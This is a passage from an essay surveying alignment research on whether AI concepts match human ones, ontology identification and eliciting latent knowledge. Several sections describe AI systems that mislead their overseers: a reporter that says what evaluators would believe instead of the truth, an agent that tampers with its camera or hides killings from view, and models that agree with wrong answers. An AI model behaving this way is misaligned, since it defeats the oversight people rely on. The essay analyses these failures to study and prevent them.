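| New translator, ordinary questions and answers | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Older matching method, same texts | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |
| New translator, medical records | 0.85 | 8% | 346 |

The first row is strong evidence that the two models arrange ordinary text similarly, because the models had different designs and training data, and the translator was trained without any matched pairs. But the similarity score is almost useless as a sign of success, since the older method scored 0.85 without ranking any text correctly.

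The translator that Jha and colleagues describe as robust on unfamiliar text worked well on tweets and, for some pairs of models, on medical records. For Granite and GTE, the correct medical record had an average rank of 346, which is within the closest 5% of records, so the translator usually found the right region rather than the exact record. The models may represent medical details differently, the translator may not have learned how to convert them, or medical records may be harder to tell apart. Translation to CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, was less successful. The correct match ranked first for 35% of texts translated from Granite and almost none from GTE.

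### Convex regions inside networks

Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are convex regions, and critics replied that we can make almost any concept convex by choosing different dimensions. In a trained network, the dimensions are the activations. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the classes that networks recognize are convex in those dimensions.

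One test used ten points on the straight line between the activations of two inputs that the network put in the same class, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The score was the share of points that the network still put in that class. The other test followed paths through neighbouring inputs instead of straight lines, because a class may occupy a curved region.

In networks for images, sound, text, human movement and blood cells, classes were much more convex than random classes. Fine-tuning a network to recognize the classes generally made them more convex. Classes that were more convex beforehand tended to be easier to recognize after fine-tuning, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounts for about 5% of the variation. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a university announcement, makes the link sound much stronger by saying that more convex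 regions lead to better learning.

Tětková and colleagues also prove that classes are always convex in a network's last layer. The network scores each class by a weighted sum of the activations, and the region where one class scores highest is convex. The same would be true of a network trained to label stones "grue" and "bleen", so convexity there is no evidence that a concept is natural. Convexity in earlier layers, before fine-tuning, is more informative because nobody has yet trained the network on those labels.

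### Different features from the same model

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, do not always find the same features. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. When the autoencoders learned about 131,000 features from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues (2025) also concluded that these autoencoders do not find a canonical set of units.

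*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that language models and people strike different balances between saving memory and preserving detail in their concepts. For example, someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids", which takes less memory but loses detail. According to the paper, its measures do not capture every aspect of human concepts.

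The disagreement between autoencoders may be less serious than it looks. Koepke and colleagues found agreement on broad structure and disagreement on details. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in autoencoders. The features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information the model needed for its predictions. The others had little effect individually, but together they covered much the same parts of the activations each time. The two psychologists' pairs of abilities likewise covered the same test scores.

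The disagreement among these autoencoders makes differences between models' concepts harder to measure, but it does not show that such differences exist, because the autoencoders all described the same model. Separate evidence that models vary comes from *Individual differences among deep neural network models*. In that study, image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights had similar accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9% for one design, but their deeper layers arranged the same images differently.

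### Comparisons with people

Most of these studies compare models with each other, but one of the clearest comparisons with people concerns colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occurred together in images, and separately by how language models represented colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar people find the colours, even though the language models had learned only from text. However, people wrote that text, so the models may have learned the arrangement from the way people see colour.

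*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compared image models with data on human behaviour. Models with more convex concepts tended to match people better. This correlation does not show that convexity causes the agreement.

### Why agreement on ordinary inputs is not enough

A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. Two concepts, such as "green" and "grue", can have the same extension among ordinary things but differ on unusual ones. Every measure that Shi and colleagues discuss compares models on a particular set of samples, so it cannot detect a difference that appears only outside those samples. A sample can also easily miss unusual cases that do occur. If two concepts disagree about one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of containing no such input.

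Testing only unusual cases may not help either. Suppose half of a set of stones are green and half are blue. Model A represents the stones by colour and size, and model B by grueness and size. Size matters much less than the other property in both models, so a stone's nearest neighbours always share its colour in model A and its grueness in model B.

| Stones in the sample | Neighbours that the models share |
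|---|---|
| All examined before t | 100% |
| All first examined after t | 100% |
| Half from before t and half from after | slightly under half |

Both models divide the later stones into the same two groups, because all the green ones are bleen and all the blue ones are grue. They differ only on a mixed sample of earlier and later stones, where model A puts a later green stone with the earlier green stones and model B puts it with the earlier blue ones. To compare two models' concepts, we therefore need to test how they relate unusual cases to ordinary ones.

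*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar criticism using what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to several kinds of thing, it is unclear whether the state represents just one of them or any of them. So even if two models have matching states, we may not know what either state represents. The paper suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks. This would help if the tasks included cases where the possible meanings lead to different actions.

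### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on more capable systems

Current measurements also don't show whether concepts will remain translatable as AI systems become more capable. Wentworth thinks this question explains most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's claim that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use".

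Wentworth expects natural abstraction to hold for most human concepts, even in very capable systems. If so, researchers should be able to find short translations that remain accurate in unfamiliar situations. He thinks there is a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right. In that case, he would expect translations to be very long or impossible, and AI concepts to become more alien as systems became more powerful. Methods for examining a model's internals would find only weak correlations that failed on new cases.

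Yudkowsky's reply to the post is more moderate than this description. He expects considerable agreement on concepts used purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects less agreement on concepts related to action, and the least on "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI system might instead classify things by which of seven methods would work on them, though Yudkowsky allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI system. He considers human values heavily reflective.

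Another commenter replies that human behaviour depends on what people value and find easy. A system that predicts people well would therefore probably represent these things, even if it did not apply the same concepts to itself. This is a good reason to expect a capable system to represent human values to some extent, though, as the commenter acknowledges, not to expect it to share them.

The existing experiments do little to settle the dispute because they mostly use pictures, captions and factual text, where both Wentworth and Yudkowsky expect at least some agreement. A better test would examine reflective concepts in a series of increasingly capable models. If Wentworth is right, short translations between the models' concepts and people's would keep working on unusual cases, while if Yudkowsky is right, they would become longer or fail.

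Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably direct a system towards an intended goal, even when a good translation exists. Wentworth doubts that the disagreement lies there, because he does not expect ordinary training to achieve this either. He hopes researchers will find other ways to direct a system, such as identifying its internal search process and changing what it searches for.

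## Pointing a goal at a concept in the learner's own terms

To change what an AI system searches for, researchers would first have to find the right concept inside it, even if that concept closely matches the human one. Ontology identification means finding the part of a learner's ontology that corresponds to a concept people care about.

Pointing a goal at a concept is a different problem from learning what people want. In standard value learning, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes it, people reveal their values through their behaviour, and an AI system forms its own representation of those values. But someone can know exactly what they want and still be unable to state it in the system's terms. A jeweller who wants a system to collect green stones needs to know which of the system's internal variables, if any, tracks greenness.

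Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems that need different solutions. Some arise only when a system's ontology changes, but the basic problem exists even if the ontology never changes.

### The diamond maximizer

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started to explain topics such as AI safety. Programmers want an AI system with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They can define the amount of diamond exactly, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But they may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or how the system's model represents it.

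Arbital first considers AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent related to Solomonoff's predictor. Its hypotheses are all the programs, up to some length and running time, that could predict its sensory input. The programmers know that a program's output is a prediction of the signal from the agent's camera, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. One program might predict the signal by simulating a universe in which a civilization evolves and works out the predictions. To count diamonds, the programmers would have to find that civilization, decode its thoughts and hope that it had a concept of diamond. They can therefore only give AIXI-tl goals about its sensory input, such as seeing pictures of diamonds, and it could achieve those by taking control of its own camera.

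The programmers could instead fix the representation in advance. An agent that Arbital calls AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The agent can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. This is easy, but the real universe is not made of classical atoms. The agent's best remaining hypothesis would be that a giant computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer.

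A less rigid method is a "transparent prior", which allows any computable pattern but requires every hypothesis to have a form that people can search, such as a network of causes and effects. The programmers would hope that the best hypothesis includes diamond as one of its categories. But the simplest network that fits the data might simulate some other program, and the programmers would again have to decode an arbitrary program.

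Even with a transparent prior, they would need a way to pick out the right category. Arbital suggests three.

- Matching a description: the programmers search the model for things with carbon's structure that bond to four similar things. They have to understand the model well enough to guess how it would describe carbon.
- Finding the cause of labelled pictures: the programmers define diamond as whatever caused a set of pictures of diamonds. But each picture has several causes, including the stone, the lighting and the camera, and a good fake could cause the same picture.
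- Asking about unclear cases: the system puts its questions to the programmers. It then has to find "programmer" in its ontology, which is another case of the same problem.

A commenter on the page doubts that finding the programmers is a separate difficulty, because whatever process first taught the system what a programmer is could keep that concept up to date. The commenter thinks the puzzle arises only because the example is diamond, which is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world. The criticism is fair, since current AI systems learn words such as "diamond" from text and pictures, not from type numbers. But learning a concept from examples leads to a similar problem.

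### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do, so molecular pictures would not fool it.

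Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that a learner can tell two things apart without classifying them the way someone wants. The post imagines a training set of three pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and eight other pictures, labelled negative, where at least two concepts fit all eleven labels.

| Picture | "Smile on a person" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|
| Three smiles in the training set | yes | yes |
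| Eight frowns, cats and vehicles in the training set | no | no |
| A new person smiling | yes | yes |
| A molecular smiley face | no | yes |

A machine with the broader concept could see that a molecular smiley face is not a person and still count it as a smile.

More examples would not eliminate every rival concept. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into positive and negative. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining ways, so a million labels leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). But training does not pick from these at random, so their number does not make a network likely to learn a strange concept. Modern networks classify most new pictures much as people do.

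Yudkowsky also argues that the boundary of a concept like "smile" depends on what people value, including values that did not affect the training labels. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not teach a machine how to classify a patient with severe brain damage on life support, because nobody then was in that condition. The example is less convincing for a language model that has read modern arguments about such patients, but the same difficulty arises for cases nobody has written about.

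According to the post, even the exact human concept of a smile would be a terrible goal, because a powerful machine could achieve it by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. In that case, ontology identification would have succeeded, and the mistake would be about what people want.

### Caring about ghosts

Human concepts can also fail to match anything real. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts by observing that people mostly care about latent variables in their own models of the world, such as other people's happiness, and that they care about the real values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out.

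But a latent variable belongs to a model, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't merely want to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. An AI system that used the person's model would make bad predictions, but the things the person cares about might not exist in a better model.

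Some latent variables clearly correspond to something in the world. Trees occur in many places, and examining one helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognize the pattern. Natural latents are an attempt to specify exactly when a pattern can be recognized across different models in this way. They are less helpful with ghosts, because people who care about ghosts may respond differently to learning that there are none. One person might stop caring, while another might decide that the concern was really about respecting the dead.

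Asking people to rank outcomes does not avoid the problem. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible futures. The person ranks a future low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that never reach the news. "Fewer killings are better" fits many of these rankings, but "fewer killings in the news are better" fits all of them. A system that learned the rule about news would have a reason to hide killings instead of preventing them.

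### A vault with two possible reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this difficulty into a precise problem for machine learning. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor receives a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for actions that lead to videos in which the diamond looks safe to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense account for the swap or the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it.

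Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and they hope it will learn to work as follows.

1. The predictor works out what is happening. Its model might record what is at every position in space.
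2. The reporter translates this into human concepts. It searches the positions for the diamond and checks whether any match is inside the vault.
3. It answers the question from the result.

This reporter is the direct translator. Training could instead produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

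| What happens | What people conclude from the video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | It is gone | no | no |
| A robber takes it and clumsily covers the camera | It is gone | no | no |
| A robber replaces it with a perfect fake | It is there | no | yes |

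The two reporters agree in every case that people can check, so correct training labels cannot distinguish them. This is Goodman's problem with "people can check the case" in place of "someone examines the stone before t". We could define a grue-like predicate, "safeish", for the human simulator's answers. A diamond is safeish if people can check the case and it is safe, or if they cannot check and it looks safe to them.

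The human simulator is a more serious rival than grue, however, because the training labels do come from people's conclusions about videos, whereas no process involving grue makes emeralds green. If people make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and fits the data better than the direct translator. Suppose a learner expects 1% of labels to differ from the correct reporter's answers. Each mistaken label that the human simulator predicts then multiplies the odds in its favour by 99, so three such labels would almost cancel an initial advantage of a million to one for the direct translator.

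### Moving the boundary of what people can check

With better checks, people could label more cases, much as a jeweller can test the grue hypothesis by waiting until after t. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool an observer. Suppose people could think of a hundred ways to tamper with the camera. The operator uses one of them and labels the case correctly, while the observer checks for three others and sees nothing wrong. The label counts against a reporter that simulates the observer, because that reporter would also say nothing was wrong.

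It does not count against a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred. That reporter fails only when the AI system uses a method that people would never think of. AI assistants could teach people more methods, but training might give the predictor new knowledge more easily than anyone could explain it to people. If people adopted the predictor's model directly, that model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so they could not use it to answer the original question.

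### Why simplicity may favour the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for ways to make training select the direct translator even when both reporters fit the data. An obvious candidate is to penalize description length, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to encode how each human concept appears in the predictor's model.

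But the length of the human simulator depends only on the human model, whereas the direct translator may get longer as the predictor becomes more complex. Translating into "diamond" takes few steps if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, and more if it represents the world as molecules, atoms or fields. Under the prior based on description length, a direct translator of 900 bits starts out 2^100 times as probable as a human simulator of 1,000 bits, but a direct translator of 1,100 bits starts out 2^100 times less probable. A preference for simple reporters could therefore work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. It would not fail in this way if capable systems kept concepts with short translations into human ones, as Wentworth expects.

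Penalizing slow reporters is somewhat more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. However, simulating a person may also be fast on the training cases. Another idea is to compare answers across similar cases. If two robberies differ only in whether the tampering is visible, a reporter that mentions tampering in just one of them is suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to people.

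The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the state without translating it.

None of these counterexamples shows that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method with a plausible way to fail. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that such a method is possible at about 50%.

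### Could easy cases be enough?

There is a more general reason to doubt that any automatic method could find human concepts in a model using only a narrow set of easy examples. Suppose such a method takes a predictor and correct human answers to easy yes-or-no questions, and produces a reporter. The argument starts from four premises.

1. Every case under consideration has a right answer.
2. The reporter is safe, which means that it never says "yes" when the right answer is "no". It may say "no" when the right answer is "yes".
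3. The reporter generalizes, which means that it says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
4. However large the easy set becomes, people can find a predictor whose internal calculations help with some further case.

The safety premise implies that any new "yes" must be right, so people can add that case to the easy set and run the method again to get another new case. This process continues until the reporter is right about everything, including situations that nobody today could understand. Two more premises make this hard to believe.

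5. In unfamiliar situations, the right way to extend a concept depends on what people value.
6. The easy set contains no information about values, because it consists of plain factual questions.

To illustrate the fifth premise, suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because no food on Earth could sustain it. Is it healthy? A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. To know that mirror reversal matters for the dog but not for the diamond, a system seems to need to know why people care about each, and it is unclear how it could learn that from easy factual questions. The argument's conclusion is that no method can meet all these demands, though nobody has turned it into a proof. It does not rule out people studying a model piece by piece and finding the concepts themselves.

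Critics reply that no learner that reasons from finite evidence can be perfectly safe. If each new answer has an independent 99% chance of being right, there is only about a 37% chance that a hundred answers are all right, so repeating the method soon becomes unreliable. Accepting only answers that several reporters agree on would help if their mistakes were independent, but reporters that learned from the same examples may make the same mistakes.

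Another reply is that repetition cannot create information. If the process reaches the right answer everywhere, the original examples and the method's assumptions must already have determined that answer. Supporters of the argument can accept this, since they doubt that a narrow set of examples could contain that much information.

A reporter might also answer "unclear" in difficult cases, such as when someone takes a diamond apart and reassembles it. An AI system could then choose plans whose results are clear. This would often be good enough in practice, but the mirror-image dog example shows that recognizing an unclear case may require knowing what people value.

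The argument also seems to change which cases it is about. It begins with cases that have a definite answer, but its conclusion is surprising mainly because of cases where the question's meaning depends on people's values. Including those cases gives us less reason to believe that a suitable predictor always exists, while excluding them makes it much less surprising that a reporter could be right about all the rest.

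These replies weaken the claim of impossibility, but the question of where the information comes from is still a good one. Part of the answer must be the learner's inductive bias. A language model has also been trained on a lot of text about dogs, diamonds and what people want from them, so the easy set is not its only source. Neither the inductive bias nor this text guarantees safety in cases that people cannot check.

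### Results from 2025 and 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem with the two reporters. It defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. It proves that if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, feedback on the system's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if every training label is correct. The system may learn to predict the evaluator's judgement instead. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will predict the evaluator's judgement rather than answer honestly.

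The theorem about correct labels assumes that training has no bias toward any of the systems that perform equally well. Real training methods do have inductive biases, so the result is weaker than the title suggests. It does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals or make honest answers easier to learn.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. When "not" was added to the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 classified nearly all of them backwards. These probes had learned something that matches truth for plain statements but is its opposite for negated ones, much as "grue" matches "green" only before t. Probes from the middle layers did not have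 this problem.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes generally fail to transfer to new tasks, and that probes for different tasks mostly point in very different directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

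Some researchers try to avoid human labels entirely, which would remove the human mistakes that favour the simulator. Their methods look for a concept that is already prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a concept that was not prominent, counting a poem as the better of two if it mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) identifies a related danger, that another feature may be more prominent than truth and people may not notice it.

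In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) kept the flawed feedback but described its flaws to the model. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. During training, the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied, and the prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be persuaded. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be persuaded at all, a description the model had never seen in training.

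| Training method | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The training runs behind this average varied widely. In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to use them, but in the other three it continued to agree with users too often. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically biased articles. Describing the bias during training raised the model's even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% it scored before any of this training. These results suggest that a model can sometimes extrapolate from weak evaluators to a better one. However, people could check the answers in both experiments, so neither tested the cases that matter most for the vault, where people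 can't check.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) introduced a public test of whether auditors can uncover facts that a model uses but denies knowing. The secrets can be ordinary human concepts, such as the user's gender, so the test doesn't show whether auditors could find knowledge that has no human name.

Friedl and colleagues also leave out that harder problem, because they assume the system and its developers share variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the system's model. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, study the reverse case, in which people lack a concept the model has. The missing concept can create relationships between known concepts that people cannot reconcile without it. They detected this pattern in the representations of language and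 vision models. Adding the missing concept to a simpler, interpretable model brought its representations closer to those of the larger one.

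## Whether aligned generalization needs a privileged vocabulary, and who supplies it

People could try to control which concepts a learner uses from the start, instead of looking for human concepts in a learner that already has its own. The aim would be aligned generalization, meaning that the learner applies the rule people intended to new cases. The argument for controlling the vocabulary has four premises.

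1. The training data fit many rules that disagree about new cases.
2. Which of these rules a learner prefers depends on its vocabulary.
3. Only some vocabularies lead a learner to prefer the intended rule.
4. Nothing guarantees that the learner has one of those vocabularies.

The conclusion is that someone has to fix the learner's vocabulary.

### Objections to the argument

Premise 1 is true of any finite set of data, but most of the rival rules are too strange for a real learner to adopt. A few more labels can often rule out the rest, but not when the rules disagree only in cases nobody can label, such as a theft nobody can detect. The argument therefore needs only a weaker premise, that some rules a real learner might adopt differ only in such cases.

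Premise 2 is more informative if "vocabulary" means the features a learner can use and how easily it can use them than if it means everything that affects the learner's preferences, which would make the premise true by definition. Concept ablation supports the premise in the narrower sense, because removing a concept during fine-tuning changed how models generalized from the same data. But the premise leaves out other influences, such as a network's design and training method, so fixing the vocabulary may not be enough for aligned generalization.

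Premise 3 would be false if the intended rule were easy to learn in every vocabulary a capable learner might have. Wentworth's view of natural abstraction suggests that this is roughly true for many human concepts. Conversely, a learner may not prefer the intended rule even in a human vocabulary. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, give the example of a program that learns from twenty years of biased hiring records, in which the simplest pattern is that women perform worse. An employer can state both this rule and the intended one in plain English, so the fault lies in the records. The example shows that a human vocabulary is not sufficient, but the argument requires only that a suitable vocabulary be necessary.

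The main objection to premise 4 is that the concepts of people and machines will converge as models grow. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reject this view, partly because systems that outperform people probably have concepts that people lack. They mention a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players, and say nobody yet understands the general idea behind it. But a system can gain new concepts without losing familiar ones. The comparisons of pictures and captions support premise 4 better, because the models agreed on broad categories but not on fine distinctions.

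The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. A learner could notice that several rules fit its data and ask people which one they meant. The intended rule would have to be among those it considers, but the learner would not have to prefer it. If it considers a million rules, about twenty yes-or-no questions would identify the intended one, provided each question eliminates half of the remaining rules.

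### Three ways to be privileged

A vocabulary is privileged if there is better reason to compare hypotheses in it than in its rivals. That reason can come from three sources.

- Nature: the vocabulary matches real divisions in the world, as Lewis thought natural properties do.
- Use: a community already thinks and makes predictions with the vocabulary, as in Goodman's theory of entrenchment.
- Stipulation: someone chooses the vocabulary for a purpose.

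Premises 1 and 2 don't require a privileged vocabulary. Premise 3 concerns the rule people intended, so it involves use or stipulation. If a jeweller decides that green stones always go in the right-hand tray, that is the correct rule because the jeweller chose it. Any vocabulary that makes the rule easy to learn will do, even if physicists don't need the word "green".

Nature's role in supplying the vocabulary matters most for premise 4. If learners need certain concepts to predict the world well, they will tend to acquire those concepts without help. They are more likely to acquire "tree" this way than "healthy", because the example of the mirror-image dog suggests that what counts as healthy depends partly on what people value.

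The conclusion requires only that someone stipulate a vocabulary, and any vocabulary that leads to the intended rule will do. In this respect, specifying a goal is easier than predicting the colour of future emeralds, because the jeweller can decide where green stones go, but nobody can make new emeralds green by adopting the word "green".

### Vocabularies chosen by designers

Designers can build a vocabulary into a network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with two parts. The first part estimates a set of named concepts from an image, and the second uses only those estimates to give an answer. For photographs of birds, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the answer was one of 200 species.

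To test generalization, Koh and colleagues gave each of 200 species its own type of background in the training images and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. A model could learn to identify a species by its background, just as it could learn to identify cows by the grass around them, and it would then make mistakes when the backgrounds changed.

| Model | Errors on ordinary photographs | Errors after the backgrounds changed |
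|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no named concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Both parts trained together | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| First part trained before the second | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Parts trained separately | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The named concepts probably helped because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and no single background reliably predicts it. However, these models also learned from attribute labels that the standard network did not have, so the benefit may come partly from the extra information. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily help.

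A network's output can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. The correct answer was always no, which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a second network used the two estimates to distinguish odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The estimates were probabilities, and small differences between them carried information about each digit's shape, an effect researchers call "leakage".

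Leakage gets worse if the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, a network had to determine whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but its named concepts covered only the first two. Someone who knows only whether those two are positive has to guess when one is and the other isn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that person would score 0.875. The network scored 0.999, because its estimates for the first two numbers also carried information about the third.

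This could be dangerous in medicine. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training may mix information about spread into the estimate of tumour grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

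Designers can reduce leakage by training the two parts separately and passing only yes-or-no answers between them. Parisini and colleagues say this rules out leakage by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about the images.

A strict list of concepts prevents a model from using anything its designers left out. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives the example of a model that needs a concept such as "scales" to recognize reptiles. Because real lists are usually incomplete, he argues that accuracy requires some leakage, or use of information outside the listed concepts, and that suitable training can still make the model respond properly when people correct its concepts. This defence is reasonable for familiar cases, but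 leaked information could also include the background behind a bird, the sort of feature that fails in new settings. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but treats it as a problem for neural networks in general. Designers therefore have to choose between a list that may be too short to express the intended rule and a network that can use features they didn't choose.

### Human judgements of similarity

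People can also show a model which things they consider alike without naming any concepts. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used people's judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out.

1. They adjusted a large vision model to match people's choices, including how uncertain people were.
2. They used the adjusted model to make similar judgements about many other photographs.
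3. They fine-tuned several other vision models to reproduce those judgements.

Before this training, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits with the same colours or textures, and afterwards as similar to other animals. In a new set of comparisons between very different kinds of thing, the original models chose the same picture as most people 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained models did so 66% to 69% of the time. Chance was 33%.

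The new similarities also affected generalization. Retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where models had to learn each category from a single labelled photograph. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models often misclassify. In terms of Watanabe's theorem, human judgements supplied the weights that determine which shared properties count.

This is good evidence that a more human vocabulary can help a model generalize as people do. The tests used categories that people had defined, which probably favoured human similarity, but matching people is also the aim of aligned generalization. A more serious limitation is that people compared pictures of ordinary objects, so their answers can't distinguish between two rules that differ only on things nobody has seen.

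### Human text

A language model acquires a vocabulary from its training text, so nobody has to list the concepts or collect judgements of similarity. This vocabulary is privileged because people already use it. But emergent misalignment shows that a model with human concepts, such as "malicious character", can still learn rules that nobody intended.

Models can also connect familiar words with unexpected meanings. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to Google's language model Gemma. They adjusted only the numbers that represented this word, until Gemma replied with a single sentence when they used the word to describe the answer they wanted. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

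They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" without using the invented word, and its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had taught it the invented word. Few people would guess that "a lack answer" means a short one. The two models may have learned the association from similar training data, but the result shows that a model can use people's words without attaching the same meanings to them.

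### Concepts that people learn from models

If a model has useful concepts that people lack, people could learn them. AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that corresponded to plans in its play. They kept those that could help another AI system choose moves and that contained information missing from human games.

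They then tested four leading grandmasters. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

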